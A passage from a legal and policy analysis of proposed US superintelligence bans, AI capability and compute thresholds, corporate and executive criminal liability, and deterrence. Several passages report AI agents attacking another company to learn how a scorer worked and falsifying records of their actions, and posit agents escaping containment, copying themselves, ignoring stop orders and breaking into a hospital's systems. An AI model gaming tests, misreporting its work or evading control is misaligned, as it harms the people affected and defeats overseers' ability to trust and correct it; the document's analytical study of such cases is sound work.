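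By late November 2026 neither the Senate version, S. 5493, nor the House version, H.R. 10538, had left committee. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. They will be in a better position then, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Casar has also floated a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. But President Trump could veto either bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and that government documents would from now on replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests that he did not know what the word meant.

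### Three systems on which to test the definitions

Applying the bill's definitions to particular systems shows whether its ban on superintelligence covers only machines that do not exist yet.

A current frontier model writes code, translates and solves mathematical problems better than most people. Whether it "exceeds human cognitive performance" depends on which humans the court compares it with. If the comparison is with an average adult, the model might already exceed human performance in most domains that involve working at a computer. If it is with the best specialist in each field, the model is probably still legal. The court would also have to decide what counts as a domain, and whether managing a hospital ward for a year counts as one alongside translation. The developer would have had a much weaker defence under the wording of 3 September, which required a system only to match humans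 across a broad range of tasks.

The developer's bigger problem is the list of precursors. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that AI models can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. It cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research explained most of the acceleration. A defence lawyer could argue that well-specified tasks are only part of research and that a doubling does not count as "greatly". But the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", so a prosecutor who proved automation would not need to prove any particular speed.

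The sponsors may not regard this as a mistake. They want to stop advanced development for a time, and Casar has said that he wants to halt AI's capacity to develop new AI. The bill's title is still misleading if its main effect would be to outlaw current products. A company that had a model with the banned capability on its servers when the law took effect would be in unlawful possession from the first day, unless Congress allowed time to remove the capability or delete the model.

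A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligence under either wording, because chess is only one domain and the program can't overthrow a government. The same goes for a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. But a narrow program that designs lethal viruses could be more dangerous than a general chatbot. The main definition probably doesn't cover it, because the program can't outperform people in most domains or carry out a plan to destroy humanity without human help. A precursor covering biological weapons would cover it, which is a good argument for having a list of precursors.

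The list can also cover ordinary software. Machine-learning engineers have for years used programs that try thousands of settings for a new model and keep the best, which automates part of AI research. A court would probably hold that Congress meant automating all or most of the process, but engineers facing 20 years in prison would want that written into the statute.

The hardest case is a model that becomes dangerous only after someone changes it. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking, then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download it. A stranger spends $300 retraining it to comply, connects it to hacking tools, and soon has a system that can hack effectively. The company could be liable under the summary of 3 September, which defined superintelligence to include systems that can "easily be modified".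 Jurors would have to decide what "easily" means. Most would probably accept that $300 is easy and that $50 million is not, but costs in between would be harder to judge.

If the law covers only what a system can do as it stands, the company has a stronger defence, because it can argue that its model did not display the characteristic and that the stranger created one that did. This is fair to a company that took serious precautions, but it also encourages companies to publish dangerous models with flimsy safeguards and blame whoever removes them. A prosecutor could reply that a model that refuses to hack still has the ability to do it.

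Even that reply does not cover abilities that nobody knew about. A model can become more capable months after its release if somebody finds a better way to use it. Someone who owns a copy could then possess a banned system without having done anything. The recklessness requirement protects the owner until he learns of the new abilities, after which he would have to delete his copy.

### Whether developers would have fair notice

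The US Constitution requires criminal laws to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what they forbid. Courts strike down laws that are too vague, partly because people can't tell how to obey them and partly because police and prosecutors could use them against anyone they disliked.

The words "could lead to" are the most vulnerable to a challenge for vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. Anyone applying "could lead to superintelligence" would have to imagine the future of a technology, which is no easier. The phrase could cover long-term memory for AI systems, faster chips, or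 even a good textbook.

If the list of six characteristics is complete, "could lead to" merely explains why they are listed, and a developer can concentrate on the list. If the six are only examples, someone could go to prison over a characteristic that Congress never mentioned. Courts usually try to save a statute by reading it narrowly, so a judge would probably confine the crime to the six listed characteristics.

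Supporters of the ban can point out that criminal law already uses many vague terms. English juries decide whether driving fell "far below" the standard of a competent driver, and American antitrust law has sent executives to prison for "unreasonable" restraints of trade. In *Johnson*, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. American courts also tolerate more vagueness in laws that require a guilty mind, and in laws about business, since companies have lawyers and can ask regulators for guidance. An executive whose own staff have told him that the model automates research could hardly claim he had no warning. These arguments are strong in clear cases but weaker for a developer whose model is near the line, particularly before the new department exists to answer questions.

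Katalina, a lawyer who posts on the forum LessWrong, supports a credible ban but does not think this defence of vague terms works for AI. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), she argues that society can tolerate a court confusing murder with manslaughter, but could not survive many errors about extinction. She also worries that companies employ lawyers to find the limits of a vague rule. Multinationals legally avoid most of the tax that legislators meant them to pay, "maybe 80%" by her guess, and a ban on dangerous AI that companies avoided to the same extent would be close to useless.

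Vagueness can also make people more cautious, because those who aren't sure where a line is may stay well back from it, especially if crossing it means prison rather than a fine. Katalina accepts that prison discourages people from testing the limits of ordinary criminal laws. For someone who thinks AI development is likely to kill everyone, wide caution around the ban is an advantage. For everyone else it has a drawback, because the ban would also worry researchers working on harmless medical software.

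She objects most strongly to bans that define the forbidden system by its outcome, for example as anything that could cause human extinction. If the law applies only after the outcome occurs, nobody will be left to enforce it. That criticism does not quite fit the Sanders and Casar bill, which refers to a system's ability to disempower humanity and does not require it to have done so. Courts convict people for possessing unexploded bombs, but an expert can detonate a sample of the explosive and tell the jury what happened. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a system that might overthrow the government, so that part of the definition is likely to be of little use to a prosecutor who has to prove her case beyond reasonable doubt.

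Katalina would instead ban measurable precursors, as nuclear agreements limit quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium. She also wants strict liability, so that a developer would be liable for crossing the threshold regardless of what it knew. Her examples, such as data protection and defective products, mostly concern fines and compensation. She also mentions American export controls, but exporters can be imprisoned under those only for wilful violations. Strict criminal liability with a 20-year maximum sentence would be unusually harsh on a developer whose model turned out to be more capable than anyone had reason to expect.

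Legislators can also make a definition narrower by requiring several characteristics together. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the programme would assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. This description would exclude chess programs and tools for tuning models, but it would also exclude virus-design programs, and a system that met all of it might already be too capable to stop. Officials would use Hawley's description to decide what to test, so a mistake would mean an unnecessary test, whereas a mistake about who has broken a criminal ban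 could put an innocent person in prison.

### Computing power as the threshold

Computing power is the easiest precursor to measure. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (each of the model's adjustable numbers) and each token (each word or part of a word in the training data):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the bill's threshold of 10^25. With 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the figure is 4.5 × 10^25, well above the threshold. A company can calculate this before it starts training, so it has clear notice of whether it would cross the threshold. Prosecutors would also have good evidence, because a training run of that size leaves records with chip suppliers, data centres and electricity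 companies.

The threshold is a fairly poor measure of danger. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly twice the threshold, and many people have used it without a catastrophe. A small model trained on the genomes of viruses could be far below the threshold but still be much more worrying.

Companies could also stay under it without giving up much capability. They could:

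- stop at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and spend the money they saved on better data;
- train a small model on the answers of a large one, perhaps a foreign one, so that it picks up many of the same abilities for a fraction of the computation;
- build several specialised models, each under the threshold, and connect them;
- let a permitted model think for longer, or run thousands of copies of it together, since a limit on training does not restrict use.

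The sponsors' summary includes penalties for anyone who attempts to "circumvent" the pause. A prosecutor could use this against a company that split one training run into four on paper. It would be harder to use against a company that had found a more efficient training method, because engineers look for such methods whether or not there is a law to avoid.

Those methods also make any fixed threshold go out of date. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today, ten times the threshold, would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years and be legal. Congress or the department could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would cover more universities, small companies and eventually people with a few powerful computers at home. Computing power is therefore a reasonable trigger for a pause of a year or two, but a permanent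 ban based on it would need constant revision.

### Capabilities as the threshold

A law can instead name what a system must not be able to do. Such capabilities are closer to what people fear, and the law would apply however little the developer spent to achieve them. Katalina suggests autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception, but only as illustrations. The six precursors in the Sanders and Casar bill are an attempt to do the same.

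A capability can serve as a threshold only if someone specifies a test for it. "Can copy itself" might become "in at least one of 20 attempts, obtains a server and installs a working copy of itself there without human help". Developers and jurors can both understand that test, but its precision makes it easier to cheat. A developer can allow too little time, give poor instructions or train the model to fail that particular test. The developer can also divide the work, so that one model rents the server, another installs the copy, and neither passes the test alone. Katalina warns that companies will satisfy whatever proxy the law measures without making anything safer, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

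A model may make a test unreliable without any help from its developer. In OpenAI's July exercises, the agents attacked another company, apparently to find out how the scorer worked, and some falsified records of what they had done. A prosecutor who relies on test results from systems like these should expect the defence to question them, and a result that shows no problem is no more reliable than one that does.

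A ban based on capabilities also has a timing problem that a ban based on computing power does not. A developer knows how many operations a training run will use before it begins, but often discovers what the model can do only afterwards. The bill forbids developing a system with a banned characteristic, so a company acting in good faith could learn from its own tests that it had already done so. A recklessness requirement would protect the company if the result was a real surprise, but it also gives executives a reason not to test. An executive who never orders an evaluation leaves less evidence that he knew about the risk. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, but it is hard to prove. Magata's idea of compulsory reports would help, because if the law requires a company to run specified tests and file the results, failing to run one is itself an offence.

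A list of banned capabilities would go out of date as new dangers appeared, just as a limit on computing power goes out of date as techniques improve. Legislators who had drawn up a list in 2020 might well have left out agents that organise themselves on a hidden message board. American drug law faced a similar problem when chemists kept altering banned drugs slightly to produce legal ones, so in 1986 Congress also banned substances "substantially similar" to those on the official list. The phrase is vague, but in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court let it stand, partly because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew about the substance. An AI law could copy this arrangement, with a precise list, officials who can add to it quickly, and a catch-all crime for people who knowingly build something equivalent. Similarity would be harder to establish than it is for drugs,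 because experts could argue for weeks about whether two AI systems are substantially similar, whereas a laboratory can compare two molecules.

The easiest crime to enforce would be developing a model above a stated amount of computing power without authorisation. The developer would know in advance whether it needed permission, and the prosecutor would have to prove only the size of the training run, the missing permit and the defendant's recklessness. This offence would not cover small dangerous models, so the law would still need the list of capabilities for those. The department's officials would also still have to decide, when a company applied, whether its model was too dangerous to build. They would face the same uncertain tests and disagreement among experts, but they could refuse permission without being sure beyond reasonable doubt.

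## Making companies and executives answer for failing to prevent harm

A ban or a licensing system requires officials to decide in advance which AI systems are too dangerous to build. Legislators could instead leave development lawful and make companies criminally liable when their poor precautions lead to harm. Slabe proposes doing this through a new corporate offence adapted from a British law on failing to prevent fraud. A prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at the company had a guilty mind.

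### How prosecutors convict companies now

The American rule from *New York Central*, known as respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), makes a company guilty of its employees' crimes. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis points out that the rule applies even when the employee was disobeying orders. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened a supplier, even though his managers had told him not to.

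English courts were traditionally much stricter, attributing a crime to a company only if the offender was its "directing mind and will", which usually meant a director. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was too junior for his mistake to count as Tesco's. This test made large companies harder to convict than small ones, because the directors of large companies rarely deal with the details. Parliament relaxed it in 2023, so that a senior manager who commits an economic crime can make the company guilty too, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Bill receives Royal Assent* (2023). The government later proposed extending this change to all crimes, as Mondaq's *Major Law Reforms And Shifting SFO Guidance Impacts Corporate Criminal Enforcement* reports.

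Software poses no difficulty for criminal liability when people use it to carry out their own plan. Diamantis gives the example of two businesses that sold posters on Amazon and programmed their pricing software to keep their prices the same. American prosecutors charged executives with fixing prices, and respondeat superior made the businesses liable for what those executives did.

An AI agent that commits a crime by itself is neither an employee nor a senior manager. There may also be no guilty programmer for a prosecutor to find, because so many people are involved. Diamantis adds that the harm may come from an unexpected interaction between one company's model, another's hardware and a third's use of them.

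### Slabe's offence

Slabe's proposal has two elements and a defence:

1. The conduct of an AI system caused harm above a threshold in the statute. The prosecutor does not have to show that the system knew or intended anything, or that its conduct fits the definition of an existing crime.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes use inside the company as well as public release.
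3. The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions, and exercised due diligence, to prevent the system from causing such harm or materially assisting or encouraging it.

Slabe does not suggest a figure for the threshold. He thinks a criminal court should be able to judge OpenAI's precautions in the Hugging Face intrusion, but that intrusion fell far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk, so he would need a much lower one. A lower threshold would also cover more ordinary accidents, such as a crash involving a self-driving car or a wrong diagnosis by a medical model, because the harm doesn't have to result from anything that would be a crime if a human did it.

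Including internal use is important because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked. A company might argue that training or testing a model does not count as using it, so the statute should mention training and testing explicitly. The words "developed and deployed" also leave out a company that downloads someone else's model, removes its safeguards and deploys it. A court might treat removing the safeguards as a kind of development, but legislators could avoid the argument by writing "developed or deployed".

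The defence reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company had been careless. Here, as under the British offence, the company would have to prove that it had probably been careful, and it would lose if the jury couldn't decide. Slabe justifies this by arguing that the company has the evidence. The reversal departs from the presumption of innocence, but British employers accused of breaking workplace safety law have had to prove since 1974 that they did everything reasonably practicable. It is also easier to accept when the defendant is a company, which cannot go to prison.

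Slabe says that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about". That depends on whether jurors can recognise that a lab's precautions were reasonable even though they failed to prevent a disaster. After hearing how people died, jurors may think that any precaution the lab left out was obvious.

The opposite danger is that a company escapes liability because its competitors were just as careless. Courts have dealt with this in civil cases such as *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the owners of two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm argued that few tugs carried the radios that would have warned them. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company might go further and argue that nobody knew how to contain a system like its own, but a jury could reasonably conclude that the company therefore should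 not have run it.

Beyond financial penalties, Slabe wants courts to be able to withdraw a convicted company's model, withhold one of the model's capabilities, or put the company on probation and supervise its compliance programme.

### The British model and its record

Slabe takes his structure from section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which applies to large organisations, defined as those that meet at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Such an organisation commits an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it or its clients. Associates include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was not reasonable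 to expect it to have any. The only penalty is a fine.

Suppose a salesman at a large software company lies to a hospital about what a product can do. The prosecutor has to prove the fraud, but not that a director knew about it. The company then has to show what it did to stop its sales staff from lying.

If an AI sales agent told the same lie on its own initiative, section 199 would not apply, because an AI system is not a person who can be associated with the company and can't be dishonest in the legal sense. Slabe's offence therefore requires neither a human associate nor an underlying crime. This is a significant change because the fraud makes the event wrongful in the British offence, while in Slabe's version whether an event is a crime depends only on the size of the harm and the quality of the precautions.

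A similar law for AI would also be better without the part of the British defence that applies when it was unreasonable to expect a company to have any prevention procedures. A developer might make that argument about exactly those systems that nobody knows how to control.

British prosecutors have had failure-to-prevent offences since 2011, when it became a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery. They have obtained few convictions. At least four companies have been convicted of the bribery offence: Sweett Group, Skansen Interiors, Petrofac and Glencore's British energy business. Only Skansen fought the charge in front of a jury. It had stopped trading and had no assets by the time it was convicted, so the judge imposed no penalty. A responsible lab can take little reassurance from the verdict, because the jury found Skansen's procedures inadequate even though it was a small company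 that had reported the bribes to the authorities itself.

Most cases end in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which the prosecutor suspends the charge while the company pays a penalty and reforms, and drops it if the company complies. Airbus settled five counts of failing to prevent bribery this way in 2020, according to a *DPA tracker* for lawyers. In May 2026 the defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs, in a case begun in 2018. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) raises the possibility that the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) relies on such settlements because it struggles to win contested trials. The SFO's case against London Mining collapsed in 2026 after almost a decade, when the office admitted that old software had missed almost 600,000 items of evidence. A prosecutor searching the records of a thousand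 AI agents could easily miss evidence too.

The later offences have been used even less. Tax officials brought their first case for failing to prevent the facilitation of tax evasion in August 2025, almost eight years after the offence began, according to Simmons & Simmons' *First prosecution for failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion* (2025). The trial is due in September 2027. Section 199 has been in force only since September 2025, so it is too early to judge its effect.

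Slabe accepts that offences like these rarely produce convictions and says his aim is to change how companies behave. Mondaq's *The Compliance Conundrum* partly supports him. It says the bribery offence did not bring the big increase in enforcement that many expected, but significantly changed how companies manage risk. This is the opinion of lawyers who advise companies on compliance, and it doesn't show how much bribery the offence prevented.

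### Treating the AI system as an employee

Diamantis would keep the existing crimes and change whose conduct counts as the company's. The law holds companies responsible for what their employees do because companies control their employees and benefit from their work. He argues that the same reasons apply to software.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) would hold a company liable for a system that it both controls and benefits from, because he finds either condition too broad on its own. Benefit alone might make a shop answer for its bank's fraud-detection software, and control alone might make a company answer for software that it runs entirely for someone else's benefit. He calls a system that meets both conditions an "employed algorithm" and would make the company liable exactly as if the system were a human employee. Because judges created respondeat superior, he thinks they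 could extend it without waiting for Congress.

He also wants to remove an incentive for companies to replace employees with software, which can now reduce their risk of prosecution even if the software does the job worse. A bank can be guilty of a crime if one of its traders manipulates a stock's price, but it may not be if a program learns to do the same by itself.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had a guilty mind. Diamantis (2019) proposes that courts attribute to the company whatever mental state they would attribute to it if employees had behaved as its software did. For example, if a bank's lending software turned down qualified black applicants month after month, a court could infer the same intention it would infer if a loan officer had done so.

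Slabe calls this "an elegant repair" but has three objections. One is that the company's precautions would make no difference to its guilt. That is true, but the present American rule already works this way for crimes by human employees, and Hilton was convicted despite its instructions to staff. Another is that a pattern of behaviour may be difficult and expensive to prove. In the Hugging Face case, however, hundreds of agents joined the attack, so a court willing to infer intention from behaviour would have plenty of evidence.

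His remaining objection is that prosecutors would have to fit an AI system's conduct into crimes written for humans. How serious this is depends on the crime. Hacking fits quite well, because it consists of entering a computer without permission. Fraud is harder, because it requires dishonesty, and experts could argue at length about whether a language model had lied or made a mistake.

The idea of control also causes a problem in the cases that matter most here. If an agent has escaped, copied itself to other computers and ignored instructions to stop, the company can say that it no longer controls the agent. A court would have to look at the control the company had when it designed and launched the agent, because otherwise the worst failures of control would be a defence.

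### Executives

When a company is fined, its shareholders bear the loss, and the executive who took the risk may already have left. Two US Supreme Court decisions allow prosecutors to charge executives personally for crimes they did not commit themselves or know about.

In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and adulterated medicines, although he had no personal involvement in the shipments. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in a warehouse belonging to a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The chain's president said he had relied on his staff to deal with the rats. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. Executives can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to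 prevent the violation.

Park's fine was $250, but executives can also go to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

Slabe uses the two cases to show that American law already separates the act from the fault. The cases interpret a statute on food and medicines, so they don't apply to AI developers, but Congress could write the same rule into an AI law. The responsible executive would be whoever had the power to stop a release or a test, which would largely solve the problem of assigning responsibility when so many people work on each system. A company could not protect its chief executive by appointing a head of safety with no authority, because the head of safety could argue that she was powerless to prevent the harm and the chief executive could not.

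British legislators chose a more demanding offence for bankers. After the financial crisis of 2008, taxpayers rescued several banks, but nobody went to prison for running them badly. Parliament responded in 2013 with an offence that people usually call reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. The prosecutor must prove that:

- a senior manager took a decision, or failed to prevent one;
- the manager knew that it might cause the bank to fail;
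- his conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in his position;
- the decision did cause the bank to fail.

The offence came into force in March 2016 and carries a maximum sentence of seven years. No one appears to have been prosecuted for it in the ten years since. No large British bank has collapsed in that time, so the lack of prosecutions might mean that the threat worked, that new capital rules worked, or that the offence is too hard to prove. It does look hard to prove, because banks usually fail after many decisions by many people, and a manager can blame the economy.

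An AI version of the banking offence would punish a senior manager whose decision caused a catastrophe, if the manager knew it might do so and behaved far worse than a competent manager would. Few people would think that conviction unfair. But requiring a catastrophe is an even bigger problem for AI than for banking, because the state can rescue depositors and hold a trial after a bank fails, and it might not be able to respond that way after an AI catastrophe. Legislators could drop the requirement and punish the decision itself, as Parliament punishes dangerous driving even when nobody is hurt.

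### Strict criminal liability

Under strict criminal liability, a company would be guilty whenever its system caused enough harm, however careful it had been. Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk.

The main attraction is that the court would not have to decide what counts as a reasonable precaution. For advanced AI, that question might turn into a contest between expensive experts, and a company with a thick file of safety policies might win it without being any safer. A strict rule also removes the incentive, which a recklessness requirement creates, to avoid testing. (Slabe's offence partly removes it too, because a company that never tested its model would struggle to prove due diligence.)

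One precedent is *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), in which a paper mill was fined £20 for polluting a river after leaves and brambles blocked its pumps. The House of Lords upheld the conviction although nobody had proved that the mill knew about the overflow or had been negligent.

Strict criminal liability is harder to defend when the penalties are large. American courts mostly limit it to regulatory offences with modest penalties. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to ten years in prison for owning an unregistered machine gun, and the Supreme Court held that the prosecutor had to prove he knew the gun could fire automatically. A fine large enough to worry a frontier AI developer, or an order to withdraw its main product, would be far more severe than the penalties these regulatory offences usually carry.

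Slabe objects that a strict rule convicts careful companies as well as negligent ones. Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careless one has a 1 in 20 chance. The strict rule would convict the careless company 50 times as often, so it would still reward care. But a careful company that was unlucky would receive the same conviction as a careless one. The public would learn from the verdict only that the harm had happened, which they already knew. If the purpose is to make the company pay, civil law can do that without a criminal conviction.

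He would accept strict liability for missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. That seems right, because a company can make sure it meets a deadline even though it can't guarantee that a new kind of system will never hurt anyone.

### One incident under each rule

Suppose a developer sets 300 agents to practise hacking. Some of them reach the internet and break into a hospital group's computers to get more processing power. The computers stop working and four patients die. Two weeks earlier, an engineer had seen agents reach the internet in a smaller test and had asked for the connection to be blocked. The head of testing agreed with her but had no authority to delay the work. The chief executive, who could have delayed it, read the engineer's report and kept to the schedule because the repair would have taken a week.

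In one variation of this case, the company was careful. It had blocked the connection, hired outsiders to look for ways out and monitored the agents, but the agents escaped through a software flaw nobody knew about. In another, the chief executive was just as careless as in the original case, but hospital staff noticed the intrusion and disconnected the computers before anyone was hurt.

The table assumes that four deaths meet the thresholds for harm and that courts treat the company as controlling its agents. For the rule in *Park*, it assumes that a statute forbids developers from letting their systems break into other people's computers.

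| Rule | Careless, four deaths | Careful, four deaths | Careless, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing hacking laws | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Existing manslaughter laws | Possibly the company and the chief executive | Nobody | Nobody |
| Section 199 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Slabe's offence | The company | Nobody, if the company proves its precautions | Nobody |
| Diamantis's attribution rule | The company, for hacking | The company, for hacking | The company, for hacking |
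| The rule in *Park* | The chief executive | Probably nobody | The chief executive |
| The banking offence, adapted to AI | The chief executive | Nobody | Nobody |
| Strict criminal liability for harm | The company | The company | Nobody |

The engineer is not guilty under any of these rules, and the head of testing has a good defence under *Park* because he could not stop the test. With California's threshold of more than 50 casualties, Slabe's offence would not apply to any version of the incident.

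One weakness of Slabe's offence is that a careless company escapes liability if the hospital staff act quickly enough to prevent harm, even though the company behaved no better. If the danger is a catastrophe that can happen only once, prosecutors need to be able to act on near misses. British workplace safety law already allows this, because it requires employers not to expose the public to health or safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum in London because bacteria from its cooling towers might have reached passers-by, although the prosecution had not shown that anyone had breathed them in. Nobody seems to have used this law against an AI developer, but legislators could combine it with Slabe's defence and punish companies for running dangerous systems without reasonable precautions.

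Prosecutors would still have to learn of the near misses, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even the developer may not notice them at the time. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

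## Whether the threat of punishment would deter developers

Slabe would consider his proposed offence a success if companies became more careful and prosecutors never used it. People who want long prison sentences for building superintelligence presumably hope for something similar. Both rely on deterrence, and economists have a simple model of when deterrence works.

### The expected penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, applied the economist's usual analysis of choice to crime. In his model a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from the best other use of his time and resources. Criminals have the same kinds of motive as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The simplest version of the model compares the gain with the expected penalty:

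expected penalty = probability of punishment × severity of punishment

Suppose someone can gain $1,000 by breaking a rule and has a one in ten chance of paying a $5,000 fine. The expected penalty is $500, so breaking the rule is profitable on average. A legislature could deter this person by raising the fine above $10,000 or the chance of punishment above one in five. Raising the fine seems cheaper, because changing a number in a statute costs much less than hiring inspectors.

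The threat of punishment would do little to deter developers if the crime is causing a catastrophe. Suppose an executive is deciding whether to train a system that has a 2 per cent chance of causing one, and the only relevant offence carries a 20-year sentence but applies only if the catastrophe happens. If it does happen, there is a 50 per cent chance that courts survive, and if they survive, a 30 per cent chance that a jury convicts him. When he makes the decision, his chance of being convicted is therefore 0.3 per cent.

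20 years × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.06 years, or about 22 days

Suppose that training such a system without a licence is itself a crime, and that the state detects and punishes 60 per cent of the people who do it.

20 years × 0.6 = 12 years

These numbers are invented, but the second result is 200 times the first, so the conclusion would hold even if they changed a lot. A result crime would need a sentence of 4,000 years to have the same expected penalty as the licensing offence. The licensing offence would have the larger expected penalty as long as the state punished more than 3 offenders in 1,000. Even with a three-month sentence, like those the egg company executives received, its expected penalty would be 55 days. Convicting the executive after every catastrophe that left the courts working would raise the result crime's expected penalty only from 22 days to 73.

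A legislature that wants to deter developers should therefore punish conduct that comes before the harm, such as training without a licence or skipping a required test. But under the result crime, a developer who makes a system twice as safe halves his expected sentence, whatever method he uses. Under the licensing offence, he only has to obtain the licence and keep to its terms, so if officials have chosen the wrong terms, the threat of prison will make developers follow them.

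### Developers who expect to succeed

The executive will use his own estimate of the danger, not a regulator's. If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, his expected sentence under the result crime falls from 22 days to less than three hours. Magata mentions a survey in which only a quarter of engineers were pessimistic about the world after superintelligence, but his source is a series of interviews from 2011, which is weak evidence of opinion now. Optimism would be a problem even if most researchers were worried, because the worried ones are more likely to hold back. If ten laboratories each estimate the danger and only the one with the lowest estimate goes ahead, the law has to deter that laboratory.

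A licensing offence largely avoids this problem, because an executive who is sure that his system is harmless still faces 12 years in prison for training it without permission. He might also underestimate his chances of being caught, but a visit from an inspector can correct that.

The expected gains are a bigger obstacle to deterrence. If a company expects to make $50 billion from an illegal system and has a 60 per cent chance of being punished, a fine has to exceed about $83 billion to deter it. A company that can't pay that much has no reason to fear such a fine more than a smaller one it also couldn't pay. Seizing the system works better than a fine because it removes the gain. Prison also works better against rich people, who can't pay somebody else to serve the sentence.

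Some developers want more than money. A developer who believes his system will cure most diseases might accept a serious risk of prison, particularly if he thinks no government would imprison him once it had worked. If the system instead causes a catastrophe, there may be no court left to try him. He therefore has little to fear from a trial years later. Criminal cases can be that slow, as when British prosecutors took eight years to settle with Ultra Electronics. A court order that stops the training run this month is much harder for him to ignore.

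An executive may also fear that a less careful rival will build the system first, which in Becker's terms makes obeying the law less attractive. Suppose he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies if the rival wins the race, and a 5 per cent chance if he does. Winning then cuts his own risk of death by 5 percentage points. If he expects to live another 40 years, that gains him two years of life on average (0.05 × 40), which is much less than 12 years in prison, so he will obey if he cares mainly about himself. But if he cares equally about the other eight billion people, no prison sentence is long enough to outweigh the same reduction in their risk. The threat of prison would therefore deter ambitious people more than people who sincerely believe they are saving the world.

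His reasoning depends on the rival continuing. A law that stops both of them removes the reason to race, and many developers might be happy to stop on those terms. Three of the largest have already made conditional promises to pause. But each has to believe the law will bind the others, which is difficult if one of them is abroad.

### Research on street crime

Researchers have tested deterrence mostly on street crime. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviewed this work and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of what happens next. He singled out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

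- In a randomised trial of ways to make people pay court fines, the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive, even when the stay would be short. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells".
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two convictions for serious crimes with 25 years or more for another felony. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
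- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun offenders with criminal records. Researchers compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities, and found no apparent effect on killings.
- Punishments in Florida become much harsher at 18. A study of individual criminal histories found almost no drop in offending at that age.
- In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they became adults in law. There was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

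Nagin infers that extra years on an already long sentence add little deterrence. If that is true of developers, raising a maximum sentence from 10 years to 20 would deter them much less than making a few months in prison likely.

The evidence on policing is more encouraging. In one randomised experiment, police doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence stops people from offending, and only secondarily by catching them afterwards. He also points out that before people are punished, they have to be caught, prosecuted, convicted and sentenced. Almost all the evidence that more certain punishment deters crime concerns the first step, being caught. Nobody has shown that a higher conviction rate would have the same effect, although people can lose their jobs and friends over an arrest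 even if they are never convicted.

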